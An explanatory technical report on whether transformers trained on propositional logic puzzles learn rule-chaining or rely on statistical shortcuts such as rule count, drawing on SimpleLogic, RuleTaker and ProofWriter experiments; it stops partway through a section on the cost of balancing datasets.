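# Statistical Shortcuts That Imitate Rule-Chaining in Trained Language Models

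## What is rule-chaining, and what counts as a shortcut?

Rule-chaining is the derivation of a conclusion by applying if-then rules in sequence, using the conclusion of one rule as a premise of the next. Expert systems and automated theorem provers have worked this way for decades because programmers wrote the procedure into them. A language model, a neural network that learns from examples to predict text, starts without such a procedure. But researchers have trained language models on large collections of small logic puzzles, each with a few facts, some rules and a question about what follows, and these models answer new puzzles of the same kind almost perfectly.

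A model could reach that score in quite different ways. It might apply the rules in sequence. It might have learned to rely on some property of the puzzles, such as the number of rules, that correlates with the right answer. Or it might compute the right answer in far fewer steps than applying the rules in sequence would take. Researchers call both of the last two methods "shortcuts". Distinguishing them requires a few definitions and an example small enough to work by hand.

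### Facts, rules and proofs

The simplest puzzles of this kind are about statements such as "Alice is smart", which the single word *smart* can stand for. A fact is a statement that the problem gives as true. A rule, also called a definite clause, has the form

A1 ∧ A2 ∧ … ∧ An → B

and reads "if A1 and A2 and … and An, then B". The A's are the rule's body, or premises, and B is its head, or conclusion. The query is the statement whose provability the model must judge. The running example below enlarges an illustration in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) by Zhang, Li and colleagues:

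- Facts: smart, cautious
- Rules: smart → evil; smart ∧ cautious → sad; evil ∧ sad → lonely; lonely → tired; brave → kind; kind → tired
- Query: tired

The answer does not depend on what the adjectives mean or whether smart people really are evil, so any other eight adjectives would work just as well.

A statement is provable if it is a fact or the head of a rule whose premises are all provable. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (section 5.3, *Propositional Definite Clauses*) defines a proof as a "mechanically derivable demonstration" that a proposition follows from a knowledge base. There are two standard mechanical ways to look for a proof.

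Forward chaining starts from the facts and repeatedly adds the head of every rule whose whole body it has already proved. In the example, *smart* is enough for *evil*, and *smart* and *cautious* together give *sad*, so the first round adds *evil* and *sad*. From these, the second round adds *lonely*. The third adds *tired*, which is the query, so the answer is "provable". A fourth round would add nothing, because *kind* requires *brave*, and *brave* is neither a fact nor the head of any rule. Every round before the last adds at least one new statement, so the procedure always stops quickly. Zhang and colleagues restrict themselves to definite clauses because reasoning in unrestricted propositional logic is NP-complete, and no fast general method is known for NP-complete problems.

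Backward chaining starts from the query and looks for rules that conclude it, then for rules that conclude their premises. Two rules conclude *tired*. One leads back to *kind* and then to *brave*, where that branch fails. The other leads back to *lonely*, which needs *evil* and *sad*. *Evil* follows from the fact *smart*, and *sad* follows from the facts *smart* and *cautious*, so the search reaches the same verdict.

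The successful search produces a proof tree with *tired* at the root and *lonely* beneath it. Beneath *lonely*, the tree splits into *evil* and *sad*. *Smart* is under *evil*, and both *smart* and *cautious* are under *sad*. The leaves are all facts, and *smart* appears twice. The rules *brave → kind* and *kind → tired* are distractors and don't appear in the tree. The tree uses four rules, but its proof depth is 3, because depth counts successive rule applications along the longest branch of the shallowest proof, and neither *evil* nor *sad* depends on the other.

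The twin problem changes only one word, turning the rule *smart ∧ cautious → sad* into *smart ∧ brave → sad*. Forward chaining adds *evil* in the first round and then stops, because *sad* now requires *brave*. *Lonely* depends on *sad*, and *tired* depends on *lonely*, so the query is unprovable.

But the twin still has two facts and six rules. Four of the rules still have one premise, the other two have two, and *tired* is still the head of two rules. A model that judged the query by any of these counts would give both problems the same answer and get one of them wrong. Two problems that differ as little as possible but have opposite answers form a minimal pair. A model could still tell this pair apart by some other count. For example, *cautious* now appears in no rule body and *brave* appears in two, so the number of times the facts appear among the premises drops from three to two.

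Depth is less clear-cut when a query has no proof. Zhang and colleagues work backward from the query. They find the shallowest failing branch in each possible proof tree and take the deepest of these as the depth. By this measure the twin also has depth 3, because the attempt through *lonely* fails only at *brave*, three rules below the query. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, instead count rounds of forward inference up to the one in which nothing more can follow, which gives the twin depth 1. The choice of measure matters when building a set of puzzles in which provable and unprovable problems are equally deep.

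### What a transformer does with such a problem

Almost all the models in these studies are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token position. A stack of layers then updates the hidden states. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes each layer as a combination of attention, which mixes information across positions, and a small network that works on each position separately. Attention is therefore the only way for the *smart* in the list of facts to affect the *smart* in the body of a rule. The mixing weights set how much each position takes from each of the others, and they form an attention pattern that researchers can inspect. In models such as BERT, every position can attend to every other, while models that generate text usually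 let a position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

Within a layer, the model processes all positions at the same time, but it runs the layers in order. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps the model can take one after another. This number is small. Liu and colleagues mention depths as low as six, for inputs that can run to thousands of tokens. One way to do forward chaining within this limit is to have each layer carry out one round. Zhang and colleagues showed that this is possible by choosing the weights of a BERT model by hand, which leaves open whether training would ever find such weights.

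The limit applies to direct answers, given without writing intermediate steps. In a chain of thought, the model writes the steps first, and each written token becomes input for the next pass through the layers, so the number of sequential steps it can perform grows with the text. For the running example, the written steps could be *evil*, *sad*, *lonely*, *tired*. Vompa and Tammet train on traces like this. Each trace takes the first applicable rule from left to right and ends at the query or, if the query is unprovable, when no new conclusion remains. They also point out that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no model with a bounded number of layers can solve every definite-clause problem directly. A model that answers a large enough problem directly must therefore use something other than complete forward chaining.

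Researchers have two main tools for studying the steps that a model does not write down. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's hidden states. For instance, it might use the activity after the second layer to predict whether *sad* is provable. If the probe succeeds on problems it has not seen, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the model on the running example and on the twin, replace part of the activity in the twin's run with the matching part from the running example's run, and check whether the answer changes from "unprovable" to "provable". If it does, the answer depends on something in the swapped part.

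### Two meanings of "shortcut"

The older usage comes from work on image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder testing conditions. Its best-known example is a network that recognises cows well on grass but not elsewhere, because it relies on the grass.

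They also isolated the mechanism in a toy case by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, so it had learned locations. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well (shape, location and the number of white pixels, since moons are smaller). Testing on pictures with the same arrangement cannot show which rule the network has learned. That requires a distribution shift, a change in how the test cases are sampled.

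Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on the observer, since someone could want a classifier of locations. But the definition of provability fixes the right answer to every logic puzzle, regardless of how one samples it, so a model that fails when the sampling changes has not learned the function. A statistical feature is a property of a puzzle that correlates with the correct answer. For logic puzzles, a statistical shortcut is a way of answering that uses such features and fails when the correlation changes. One example is answering "provable" whenever a puzzle has many rules.

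Liu and colleagues use "shortcut" differently, to mean a computation that gives the same results as a step-by-step process in far fewer sequential steps. For example, to check whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s, the step-by-step method reads the string from left to right and flips a switch at each 1. The shortcut adds up all the 1s at once and checks whether the total is odd. It is right for every string and does not rely on correlations. This report calls such a computation an automaton shortcut, after automata, the simple machines that Liu and colleagues study.

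A similar method works on the running example. In the round that derives *evil* and *sad* from the facts, one can also merge *evil ∧ sad → lonely* with *lonely → tired* into the single rule *evil ∧ sad → tired*. The next round proves the query, one round early. On the twin, the merged rule correctly proves nothing because *sad* is missing. Repeated merging saves many more rounds on a long chain of rules with one premise each.

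The two kinds of shortcut need separate names because they fail different tests. Changing how the puzzles are sampled makes a model with a statistical shortcut give wrong answers, but not a model with an exact automaton shortcut, which computes the correct function. If someone looks inside a model for the three rounds of forward chaining and does not find them, that is some evidence that the model does not chain rules in the textbook way, but no evidence that its answers rest on correlations.

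The distinction between computational and statistical shortcuts can be unclear in trained models. A network that has learned to count the ones must also learn which totals are odd, and it may get wrong any totals that rarely came up in training. Liu and colleagues conclude that "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts". Vompa and Tammet classify both as shortcut learning, which is reasonable if the aim is to train a model that uses neither, but less helpful for finding out which one a given model has learned.

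### RuleTaker and ProofWriter

Later work tested a belief that goes back to two papers from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) generated theories of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules and turned them into simple English. The rules were somewhat richer than those above, with relations between animals ("the cat chases the dog"), negation, and general rules about "someone". A statement that did not follow from the theory counted as false. They then trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to answer true or false directly, and called the trained models RuleTakers. Half of the answers were true, so guessing would score 50%.

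They trained separate models on questions up to a given depth and tested all of them on questions up to depth 5. The table gives the accuracy that Clark and colleagues report, in per cent:

| Depth of the test question | Trained on depth 0 only | Trained up to depth 1 | Trained up to depth 2 | Trained up to depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
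| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 |

The paper became known for the last column, where a model that had never seen a question deeper than 3 correctly answered 97.6% of those at depth 5. The model in the depth-0 column did much worse than guessing on deep questions. It had learned to call everything false unless the text stated it outright, and most of the deep questions happened to be true. This rule was perfect on the model's training distribution but failed outside it, so it exactly fits Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut.

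Clark and colleagues also ran a test similar to the twin problem. They took questions that the model had correctly answered "true" and deleted one sentence that every proof of the statement needed. The answer should then always have changed to "false", but it did so in only 81% of cases. Deleting an irrelevant sentence left the answer unchanged more than 99% of the time. On handwritten rules about birds and electrical circuits, the model trained on the deepest proofs scored above 90% on five of six sets and 76.7% on the sixth, where the failures were mostly of a type that the generator had rarely produced.

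Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, used an 11-billion-parameter version of the T5 language model to generate proofs as well as answers. One variant generated the answer and the whole proof at once. In the other, the model produced one new conclusion, a program added it to the text, and the cycle repeated until nothing more followed. This second procedure is exhaustive forward chaining, but the chaining comes from the loop around the model, which only has to apply one rule at a time.

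The variants were about equally good at the depths seen in training. When trained up to depth 3 and tested at depth 5, the step-by-step variant got 98.9% of answers and 87.8% of proofs right, while the all-at-once variant got 72.9% and 27.4%. In a version of the task that allowed "unknown" as a third answer, the all-at-once variant got 93.7% of answers right at depth 5 but only 35.1% of proofs. The scoring was strict, since a proof had to match a valid one exactly, but a gap this large is still odd for a model that reasons its way to its answers.

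Clark and colleagues left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'" and claimed only that transformers can reliably emulate the input-output behaviour of a formal reasoner, as limited "soft theorem provers". Zhang and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that neural models can learn to emulate the correct reasoning function. Vompa and Tammet describe both papers as the first empirical demonstration that transformers could work as soft theorem provers and generalise to unseen depths. Success at unseen depths was the main evidence for that reading, because a model that had merely memorised patterns of depth 3 should have failed at depth 5. But the deeper questions came from the same generator as the training questions, so a property that correlates with provability at depth 3 may well correlate with it at depth 5.

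## How did a model score almost perfectly on logic problems without learning the logic?

Zhang and colleagues kept the puzzles' depths the same but changed the program that generated them. They wrote two programs that draw puzzles from the same precisely defined set, trained a BERT model on puzzles from one, and tested it on puzzles from the other. On the deepest puzzles, its accuracy fell from above 95% to 57%, close to chance. A model trained on the second program's puzzles and tested on the first's failed even on puzzles that take one or two rule applications.

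### SimpleLogic

Zhang and colleagues call their set of puzzles SimpleLogic. Each problem uses between 5 and 30 statements, which are adjectives from a fixed list of 150. It can have up to four times as many rules as statements, so a large problem can have 120 rules, but it can also have none. Each rule has one, two or three premises. Every problem has at least one fact and a proof depth from 0 to 6. The wording follows a template ("Alice is X"), so a model needs no background knowledge and little skill at reading English. The running example, with its eight statements and six rules, is a small SimpleLogic problem.

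The set of possible problems is finite, but Van den Broeck (2023), one of the co-authors, puts its size at about 10^360 in the talk *AI can learn from data. But can it learn to reason?*

### A BERT with hand-set weights

Before training anything, Zhang and colleagues checked that BERT can solve these problems. Their Theorem 1 states that a BERT model with n layers can, with suitable weights, correctly answer every SimpleLogic problem that needs at most n − 2 steps of reasoning. BERT-base, the version they used, has 12 layers, so it can handle 10 steps, and SimpleLogic problems need at most 6.

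The proof is by construction. The first layer parses the text and turns each rule into a list of numbers with four slots, three for the premises and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a signature that identifies an adjective and a number for that adjective's truth value (1 if proved, 0 if not). A rule with fewer than three premises gets dummy premises that are always true, and a fact becomes a rule whose premises are all dummies.

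Each middle layer then performs one round of forward chaining, in two stages. In the first, attention compares each premise's signature with the signatures of all the conclusions and copies the truth value of the match to the premise. In the running example, the *smart* in *smart → evil* receives the value 1 from the fact *smart*. If several rules have the same conclusion, the proved ones get more weight. The copying is slightly inexact, so a premise ends up with a value between 0.8 and 1 if something has proved it, and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise.

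In the second stage, the small network at each position adds up the three premise values of its rule. Writing s for the sum, it sets the truth value of the conclusion to

10 · [max(0, s − 2.3) − max(0, s − 2.4)]

If all three premises are proved, their sum is at least 2.4 and the formula returns exactly 1. If even one is unproved, the sum is at most 2.2 and the formula returns 0. So the network computes a logical "and" and removes the blur before the next round. All the middle layers have the same weights, and the last layer reads off the truth value of the query. Zhang and colleagues programmed this model, and it solved every problem up to depth 10.

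The theorem shows that a trained BERT that fails on SimpleLogic does not fail for lack of layers. It doesn't show that training would find these weights, or even keep them. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) cite a demonstration by Van den Broeck in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logical reasoning problem exactly, but no longer did so after further training on instances of the same problem. They attribute this to the standard training loss. On a simpler problem, they show that this loss pulls the weights towards values that separate the sampled examples by the widest margin, and these values may give wrong answers on examples outside the sample.

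### Two ways to draw a problem

The number of possible SimpleLogic problems grows very quickly with their size. If every problem were equally likely to be drawn for the training set, over 99.99% of those drawn would have 30 statements and 120 rules, and a model would almost never see a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other methods to build training sets.

Rule-Priority (RP) generates the problem first and works out the answer afterwards:

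1. Draw the number of statements, the number of facts and the number of rules, with every permitted value equally likely, and pick the adjectives.
2. Build each rule from one to three random premises and a random conclusion that is not among them.
3. Pick the facts and the query at random.
4. Run forward chaining to find out whether the query is provable.

Label-Priority (LP) starts from the answers:

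1. Draw the number of statements and rules, pick the adjectives and divide them into layers.
2. Label each statement true or false at random.
3. Give every statement above the first layer a rule whose premises come from the layer directly below and have the same label as the statement itself.
4. Add random rules until there are enough, but leave out any rule that has only true premises and a false conclusion.
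5. Make the true statements in the first layer the facts, and pick a query at random. Its label is the answer.

The running example could have come from LP. LP could have put *smart*, *cautious* and *brave* in the first layer, *evil*, *sad* and *kind* in the second, *lonely* in the third and *tired* in the fourth, and labeled everything true except *brave* and *kind*. The third step could then produce five of the six rules, including *brave → kind*, which connects two false statements. The remaining rule, *kind → tired*, would be added at random. RP could produce the same problem by chance. The methods differ in how often they produce a given kind of problem, and therefore in how the answer correlates with features such as the number of rules. RP has stayed in use, and *To See the Unseen* (2026) generates its propositional logic problems with a similar method.

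### What happened when the generator changed

For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues drew 80,000 problems at every depth from 0 to 6, or 560,000 in all, and set some aside for testing. (Those are the numbers in the 2022 preprint. The 2023 conference version gives half as many, with identical accuracies.) They trained BERT-base for 20 passes through the data, which took less than two days on four graphics cards. The table shows the accuracy in per cent by proof depth:

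| Proof depth | Trained on RP, tested on RP | Trained on RP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on LP | Trained on LP, tested on RP | Trained on both, tested on both | Trained on both, tested on LP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
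| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

Each model did very well on new problems from its own generator and much worse on problems from the other. An obvious remedy is to train on both kinds, and the resulting model did very well on the mixture (last two columns). Zhang and colleagues then modified LP slightly so that queries tend to have more alternative proof trees. On these LP* problems, accuracy fell to 55.2% at depth 6. The researchers found no sign that adding more sampling methods to the training data would eventually produce a model that reasons.

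The LP-trained model probably doesn't get better at deeper RP problems, although its accuracy rises from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6. Figures in *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024), which repeated the experiment, imply that the share of RP test queries that are provable falls from about 80% at depth 0 to 24% at depth 6. Always answering "unprovable" would therefore score 76% at depth 6, higher than the model's score. From depth 1 onwards, the model was never clearly better than the best fixed answer for each depth.

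Enström and colleagues found the same overall pattern in their replication. Their RP-trained BERT fell to 50.0% on LP at depth 6. But their LP-trained model scored 92.5% on RP at depth 1, compared with the 66.9% Zhang and colleagues measured, so this result deserves less trust than the others. The conference version also reports that T5 behaves much like BERT.

Zhang and colleagues present these results as a paradox. A model that has learned to reason should not fail on other problems from the same set, but it is hard to see how a model that hasn't could score almost perfectly on thousands of new problems. They conclude that the model relies on statistical features, the simplest of which is the number of rules.

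### Is this an ordinary failure to generalise?

Models often do badly on data unlike their training data, but Zhang and colleagues argue in the preprint that this result is different. They give three reasons: the set of problems is confined and simple, the correct answering function is the same for every sampling method, and the training distribution covers the whole set.

The second reason is the strongest. A model that had learned the correct function would score 100% on RP, LP and LP*. The trained BERT does not, so it computes some other function. This is true even if one considers the failure ordinary.

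The third reason is much weaker, and the conference version no longer lists it. Zhang and colleagues use "covers" to mean that every SimpleLogic problem has some chance of appearing. But a training set of 560,000 problems is a tiny fraction of a space of 10^360, and most kinds of problem may be too rare to appear in it. György and colleagues give an example of how little such coverage guarantees. Suppose a learner sees random pairs of 50-digit binary numbers and must work out whether the rule behind the labels is "the first is larger" or "the first is at least as large". The two rules differ only when the numbers are equal. Every pair can occur, but the learner would need about 10^15 examples to expect to see an equal pair.

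For LP, even the literal claim is doubtful. As written, the published procedure gives every true statement above the first layer a rule whose premises all come from the layer directly below. A provable LP query therefore always has a proof in which all branches are equally long, like the proof of *tired* in the running example. But a problem could have the single fact *smart* and the rules *smart → evil* and *smart ∧ evil → lonely*, with no other rule for *lonely*. The only proof of *lonely* would then have one branch of length 1 and one of length 2, so LP could never generate a problem with this core, although RP could.

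György and colleagues don't find the results paradoxical. Ordinary training aims for a low average error on problems from one source, and a function can achieve this even if it is wrong on every problem that the source rarely produces. On this view, the high RP score was never good evidence that the model had learned the correct function.

This account seems right in theory, but the theory could not have been used to predict how small a change in the source of the problems would make the model fail. Zhang and colleagues caused the failure by using a second natural way of writing the same kind of puzzle, without searching for problems the model would get wrong. In his talk, Van den Broeck also answers whether bigger transformers would solve the problem: "No, already 99% accurate". Presumably he means that a model that makes so few errors on its own distribution has little to gain there from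 being larger.

### Could the model have learned a few rounds of chaining?

The RP-trained model stayed above 99% on LP up to depth 2. A critic could say that it did learn to chain rules, but only for about two rounds, and that Zhang and colleagues have mistaken a limited reasoner for a model that doesn't reason. They respond to the good results below depth 3 by noting that the model never reaches 100% even on its own distribution, as one would expect if it relied on features that almost never settle the answer completely. This is a poor test, since an imperfectly learned version of the right procedure would also make occasional mistakes. When György and colleagues trained a transformer to write out forward chaining on RP problems, it also fell just short of 100% on LP, scoring 99.9%.

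A better test compares a model's accuracy with what a limited reasoner would score. Suppose a model runs two rounds of forward chaining and answers "unprovable" if it has not derived the query by then. It gets everything right up to depth 2. Beyond that, it misses every provable query but still gets the unprovable ones right, because forward chaining never derives an unprovable query. Its accuracy on deeper problems therefore equals the share of queries that are unprovable. The four results for models tested on problems from their own training generator or a different one fit this prediction to very different degrees.

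The critic's strongest evidence comes from the model trained on RP and tested on LP. Its accuracy is nearly perfect up to depth 2, then falls gradually (96.0% at depth 3, 90.4% at depth 4). To explain the gradual fall, the critic would have to suppose that the model sometimes completes a third or fourth round of rule-chaining.

When tested on RP, the distribution it was trained on, the same model scores far too high for the critic's reading to explain. Based on the shares of unprovable queries in the replication, a two-round reasoner would score about 46%, 60%, 70% and 76% on RP at depths 3 to 6. The model scores 99.3%, 98.3%, 97.5% and 95.5%. So if the model does chain for two rounds, it must answer the deeper RP queries by some other method that fails on LP.

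The LP-trained model's results on RP don't fit well with the idea that it learned general chaining but only for a limited number of rounds. It scored 66.9% at depth 1, where one rule application is enough to find the answer and always answering "provable" would score about 75%. The replication's 92.5% could reflect an unreliable first round, but no more than that, since accuracy drops sharply at depth 2 in both versions. Yet the model is almost perfect on LP at every depth. Its procedure works for six rounds on LP problems but for at most one on RP problems, so it is not just general chaining that stops early. The model might have come to depend on a regularity such as the equal branches of LP proofs, though nobody has tested this.

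Extra routes to a conclusion cannot hurt forward chaining within its limit. But on LP\*, the accuracy of the model trained on the mixture fell from 99.8% to 92.5% at depth 2, and by almost two points at depth 0, where no chaining is necessary. A critic could argue instead that the model learned a different partial procedure, a backward search that checks only some of the routes to the query, so that more routes would mean more mistakes. Testing this would require knowing whether the model wrongly accepts queries or wrongly rejects them, and Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy.

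Enström and colleagues report the direction of errors for a different model, BART, which is similar in size to BERT and which they trained to write a whole proof before its verdict. The version trained on LP almost never called an unprovable RP query provable, but it recognised only 74% of the provable ones at depth 2, 35% at depth 3 and 3% at depth 6. A model that used forward chaining but stopped too early would make similar errors. Enström and colleagues instead argue that the model learned a shortcut based on the fact that deeper problems are more often unprovable. Both explanations predict the same errors. The version trained on RP erred in the opposite direction. On LP, it called unprovable queries provable in 21.8% of all problems and missed provable ones in only 3.0%. Stopping forward chaining too early can't explain this, because it would never make an unprovable query seem provable.

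A related experiment gives another reason to doubt that training simply sets a maximum depth. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) tested whether models could detect contradictions in sets of sentences such as "All p are q". Those trained on harder random problems did best on chains of length five and worse on both longer and shorter ones. A model that could follow five links should also be able to follow three. The RP-trained BERT's accuracy only ever falls as depth increases, so it may still chain rules correctly on shallow problems and rely on statistical features for the rest.

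## Which surface statistics give the answer away?

In the RP dataset, half of the problems with 38 rules are provable, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. Someone could therefore guess right on most of the large problems just by counting the rules. RP picks its facts, rules and query at random, so nobody built this correlation in deliberately. Zhang and colleagues argue that it comes from logic itself.

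### Why more rules tend to mean "provable"

Reasoning with definite clauses is monotonic, so adding facts or rules never removes a proof. This is because forward chaining only adds statements. In the twin problem, *tired* is unprovable. Adding the rule *smart → sad* would make it provable, and no further rule could make it unprovable again.

Monotonicity describes what happens when a single problem gains rules or facts, while a statistical feature is a difference between separate problems. In a generator like RP, monotonicity produces a statistical feature. Suppose the generator fixes the statements, the facts and the query, then draws the rules one at a time. Each new rule can make an unprovable query provable, but never makes a provable one unprovable. Over many runs, the share of provable queries can therefore only rise with the number of rules. The same argument works for facts.

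Zhang and colleagues say that this intuition "assumes nothing about data distributions" and should hold for any dataset that nobody has built adversarially. That claim is too strong, because the argument holds only if problems with many rules are otherwise similar to those with few. They did find that the provable share also rises with the number of rules in LP and under uniform sampling. But LP, as published, labels each statement at random without regard to the number of rules, so the argument doesn't apply there. The correlation in LP may come from a later step, such as selecting equally many problems of each depth. It also follows a different pattern in LP than in RP, so a model that learned the RP pattern would make mistakes on LP.

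The size of the effect depends on how many premises the rules have. Moore, Istrate and colleagues, in *A Continuous-Discontinuous Second-Order Transition in the Satisfiability of Random Horn-SAT Formulas*, derived a formula for random problems very similar to RP's. Let t be the share of statements that are provable. Let f be the number of facts, and r1, r2 and r3 the numbers of rules with one, two and three premises, all divided by the number of statements. Then

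1 − t = (1 − f) · exp(−(r1·t + r2·t² + r3·t³))

The left side of the equation is the share of unprovable statements. A statement is unprovable if it is not a fact (the first factor) and every rule that concludes it has at least one unprovable premise (the second factor). A rule fires only if all its premises are provable, so a rule with one premise fires with probability t and a rule with three fires with probability t³. If the equation has several solutions, the smallest positive one is correct.

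The formula gives these values for problems with 20 statements. They are approximate because the formula is exact only in the limit of very many statements.

| Facts | Rules | Premises per rule | Provable statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | one, two or three, equally often | 38% |
| 5 | 40 | one, two or three, equally often | 79% |
| 10 | 20 | one, two or three, equally often | 70% |
| 5 | 40 | always one | 87% |
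| 5 | 40 | always three | 28% |

In very large problems, the counts of facts and rules can nearly determine the answer. Moore and colleagues proved that if all rules have two premises and there are more than two rules per statement, the share of statements that can be proved jumps at a certain number of facts. With three such rules per statement, the formula gives a jump from 21% to 93% when about 10% of the statements are facts.

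Something similar happens in 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in which one must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, each offering three alternatives, holds. Here an extra clause can only remove solutions. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) explains that a random formula's chance of having a solution drops sharply at about 4.27 clauses per variable.

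Some other giveaways come from accidental flaws in a single data generator. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025), a model learned to count the distinct literals (statements or their negations) in the prompt, because the negative examples happened to contain one more. A programmer can fix that, but the correlation with rule count is harder to remove because it appears whenever someone draws rules at random in the obvious way.

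### Branching factor

Zhang and colleagues also define a less obvious feature, which is meant to capture the effect of long rule bodies:

branching factor = (number of facts + total length of all rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

The length of a rule includes its head, and a fact counts as a rule of length 1. The running example has four rules of length 2 and two of length 3, for a total length of 14. With its two facts, the branching factor is (2 + 14) / (2 + 6) = 2.0. The twin problem's rules have the same lengths, so its branching factor is also 2.0. This feature therefore doesn't distinguish the two problems either, even combined with the numbers of rules and facts.

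In RP, the share of provable queries falls as the branching factor rises. Zhang and colleagues expected this because a rule with more premises is harder to satisfy. That is true, but it is probably not the main reason. RP's rules have two premises on average, so their average length is 3. With F facts and R rules, the branching factor is then about

(F + 3R) / (F + R) = 3 − 2F / (F + R)

Differences in body length largely average out over dozens of rules, so most of the variation between RP problems must come from F / (F + R), the proportion of facts among the facts and rules. A low branching factor therefore mainly means that a problem has many facts for its number of rules. The three features overlap a good deal, so it is hard to tell which of them a model uses.

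### Does BERT use the number of rules?

A correlation in the data does not show that the model relies on it. To test whether the model relies on rule count, Zhang and colleagues built RP_balance, a version of RP in which half of the problems with any given number of rules are provable.

The simplest way to balance the answers at each rule count would be to delete surplus problems from RP. Of its 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only about 170 are unprovable, so a balanced selection could keep just 339. But 6,822 of the 6,860 problems with 38 rules could stay. There would then be twenty times as many problems with 38 rules as with 80, instead of three times as many. To keep the original mix of rule counts and dataset size, the researchers generated ten times as many problems, 5.6 million, and selected from those. This took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. They balanced the answers only up to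 80 rules, which covers 90% of RP. Going up to 110 would have required more than 100 times the original data.

The table shows the accuracy at depth 6, in per cent, with the replication by Enström and colleagues alongside:

| Trained on | Tested on | Zhang and colleagues | Enström and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| RP | RP_balance | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| RP_balance | RP | 97.0 | 96.9 |
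| RP_balance | RP_balance | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| RP | LP | 57.3 | 50.0 |
| RP_balance | LP | 68.1 | 57.2 |

The RP-trained model scores 7.2 points lower on RP_balance, where rule count no longer helps predict the answer. Because the RP_balance problems are selected from RP, Zhang and colleagues argue that only reliance on rule count can explain the drop.

The loss of accuracy is not enough to conclude that the model relies on the number of rules. For each number of rules, the selection changes the proportions of provable and unprovable problems, and unprovable problems with many rules become much more common. The loss means that the model makes more mistakes on the kinds of problem that are now more common. A model that leans towards "provable" whenever it sees many rules would make those mistakes. But such problems might also be harder for a model that ignores the count, because rejecting a query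 in a problem with 80 rules requires it to exclude many possible proofs.

The model trained on RP_balance had little opportunity to learn from rule count, yet it also scores 2.6 points lower on RP_balance than on RP. If that gap is due to difficulty, the remaining 4.6 of the 7.2 points can be attributed to the shortcut. The same subtraction in the replication leaves 4.0 of 6.8 points.

Even the remaining points may not come from rule count itself. Problems with more rules are also longer and usually have more rules that conclude the query, and a model that relied on either feature would lose accuracy on RP_balance in much the same way. The selection also changes other features, because it raises the share of unprovable problems among those with 80 rules from 7% to 50%, and the unprovable ones will tend to have fewer facts and longer rule bodies. So the experiment is good evidence that BERT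 uses rule count or something that varies with it, but it doesn't show which. A more direct test would be to take an unprovable problem, add rules that can never fire, and check whether the answer changes. Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

The RP-trained BERT can't be using rule count alone either. A model that did would score about 50% on the balanced problems, and BERT scores 88.3% even at the greatest depth.

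Balancing the training data raised BERT's accuracy on LP at depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%, though the replication found a smaller gain. Enström and colleagues' BART model that writes whole proofs also improved, from 63.4% to 71.6%. But even the larger BERT gain removed only about a quarter of the model's errors at depth 6, so most of the failure on LP must have other causes.

It is also odd that the model trained on RP_balance did slightly better on RP, where rule count is still a useful clue. Perhaps the model learned more from the balanced data because they contain more problems where guessing from the number of rules gives the wrong answer. That could also explain some of the gain on LP.

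### What it costs to remove a feature

The cost of balancing follows from a short calculation. Suppose N problems have the same value of some feature, and a share p of them, more than half, are provable. Only (1 − p)N are unprovable, so a balanced selection can contain at most 2(1 − p)N problems. To end up with N again, one has to generate k times as many, where 2(1 − p)kN = N. Therefore

k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

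For problems with 80 rules, p is 0.927 and k is about 7. Zhang and colleagues report what happens in RP when one fixes several features at once:

| Feature values | Share provable | k from the formula | k reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 | 55.6 |

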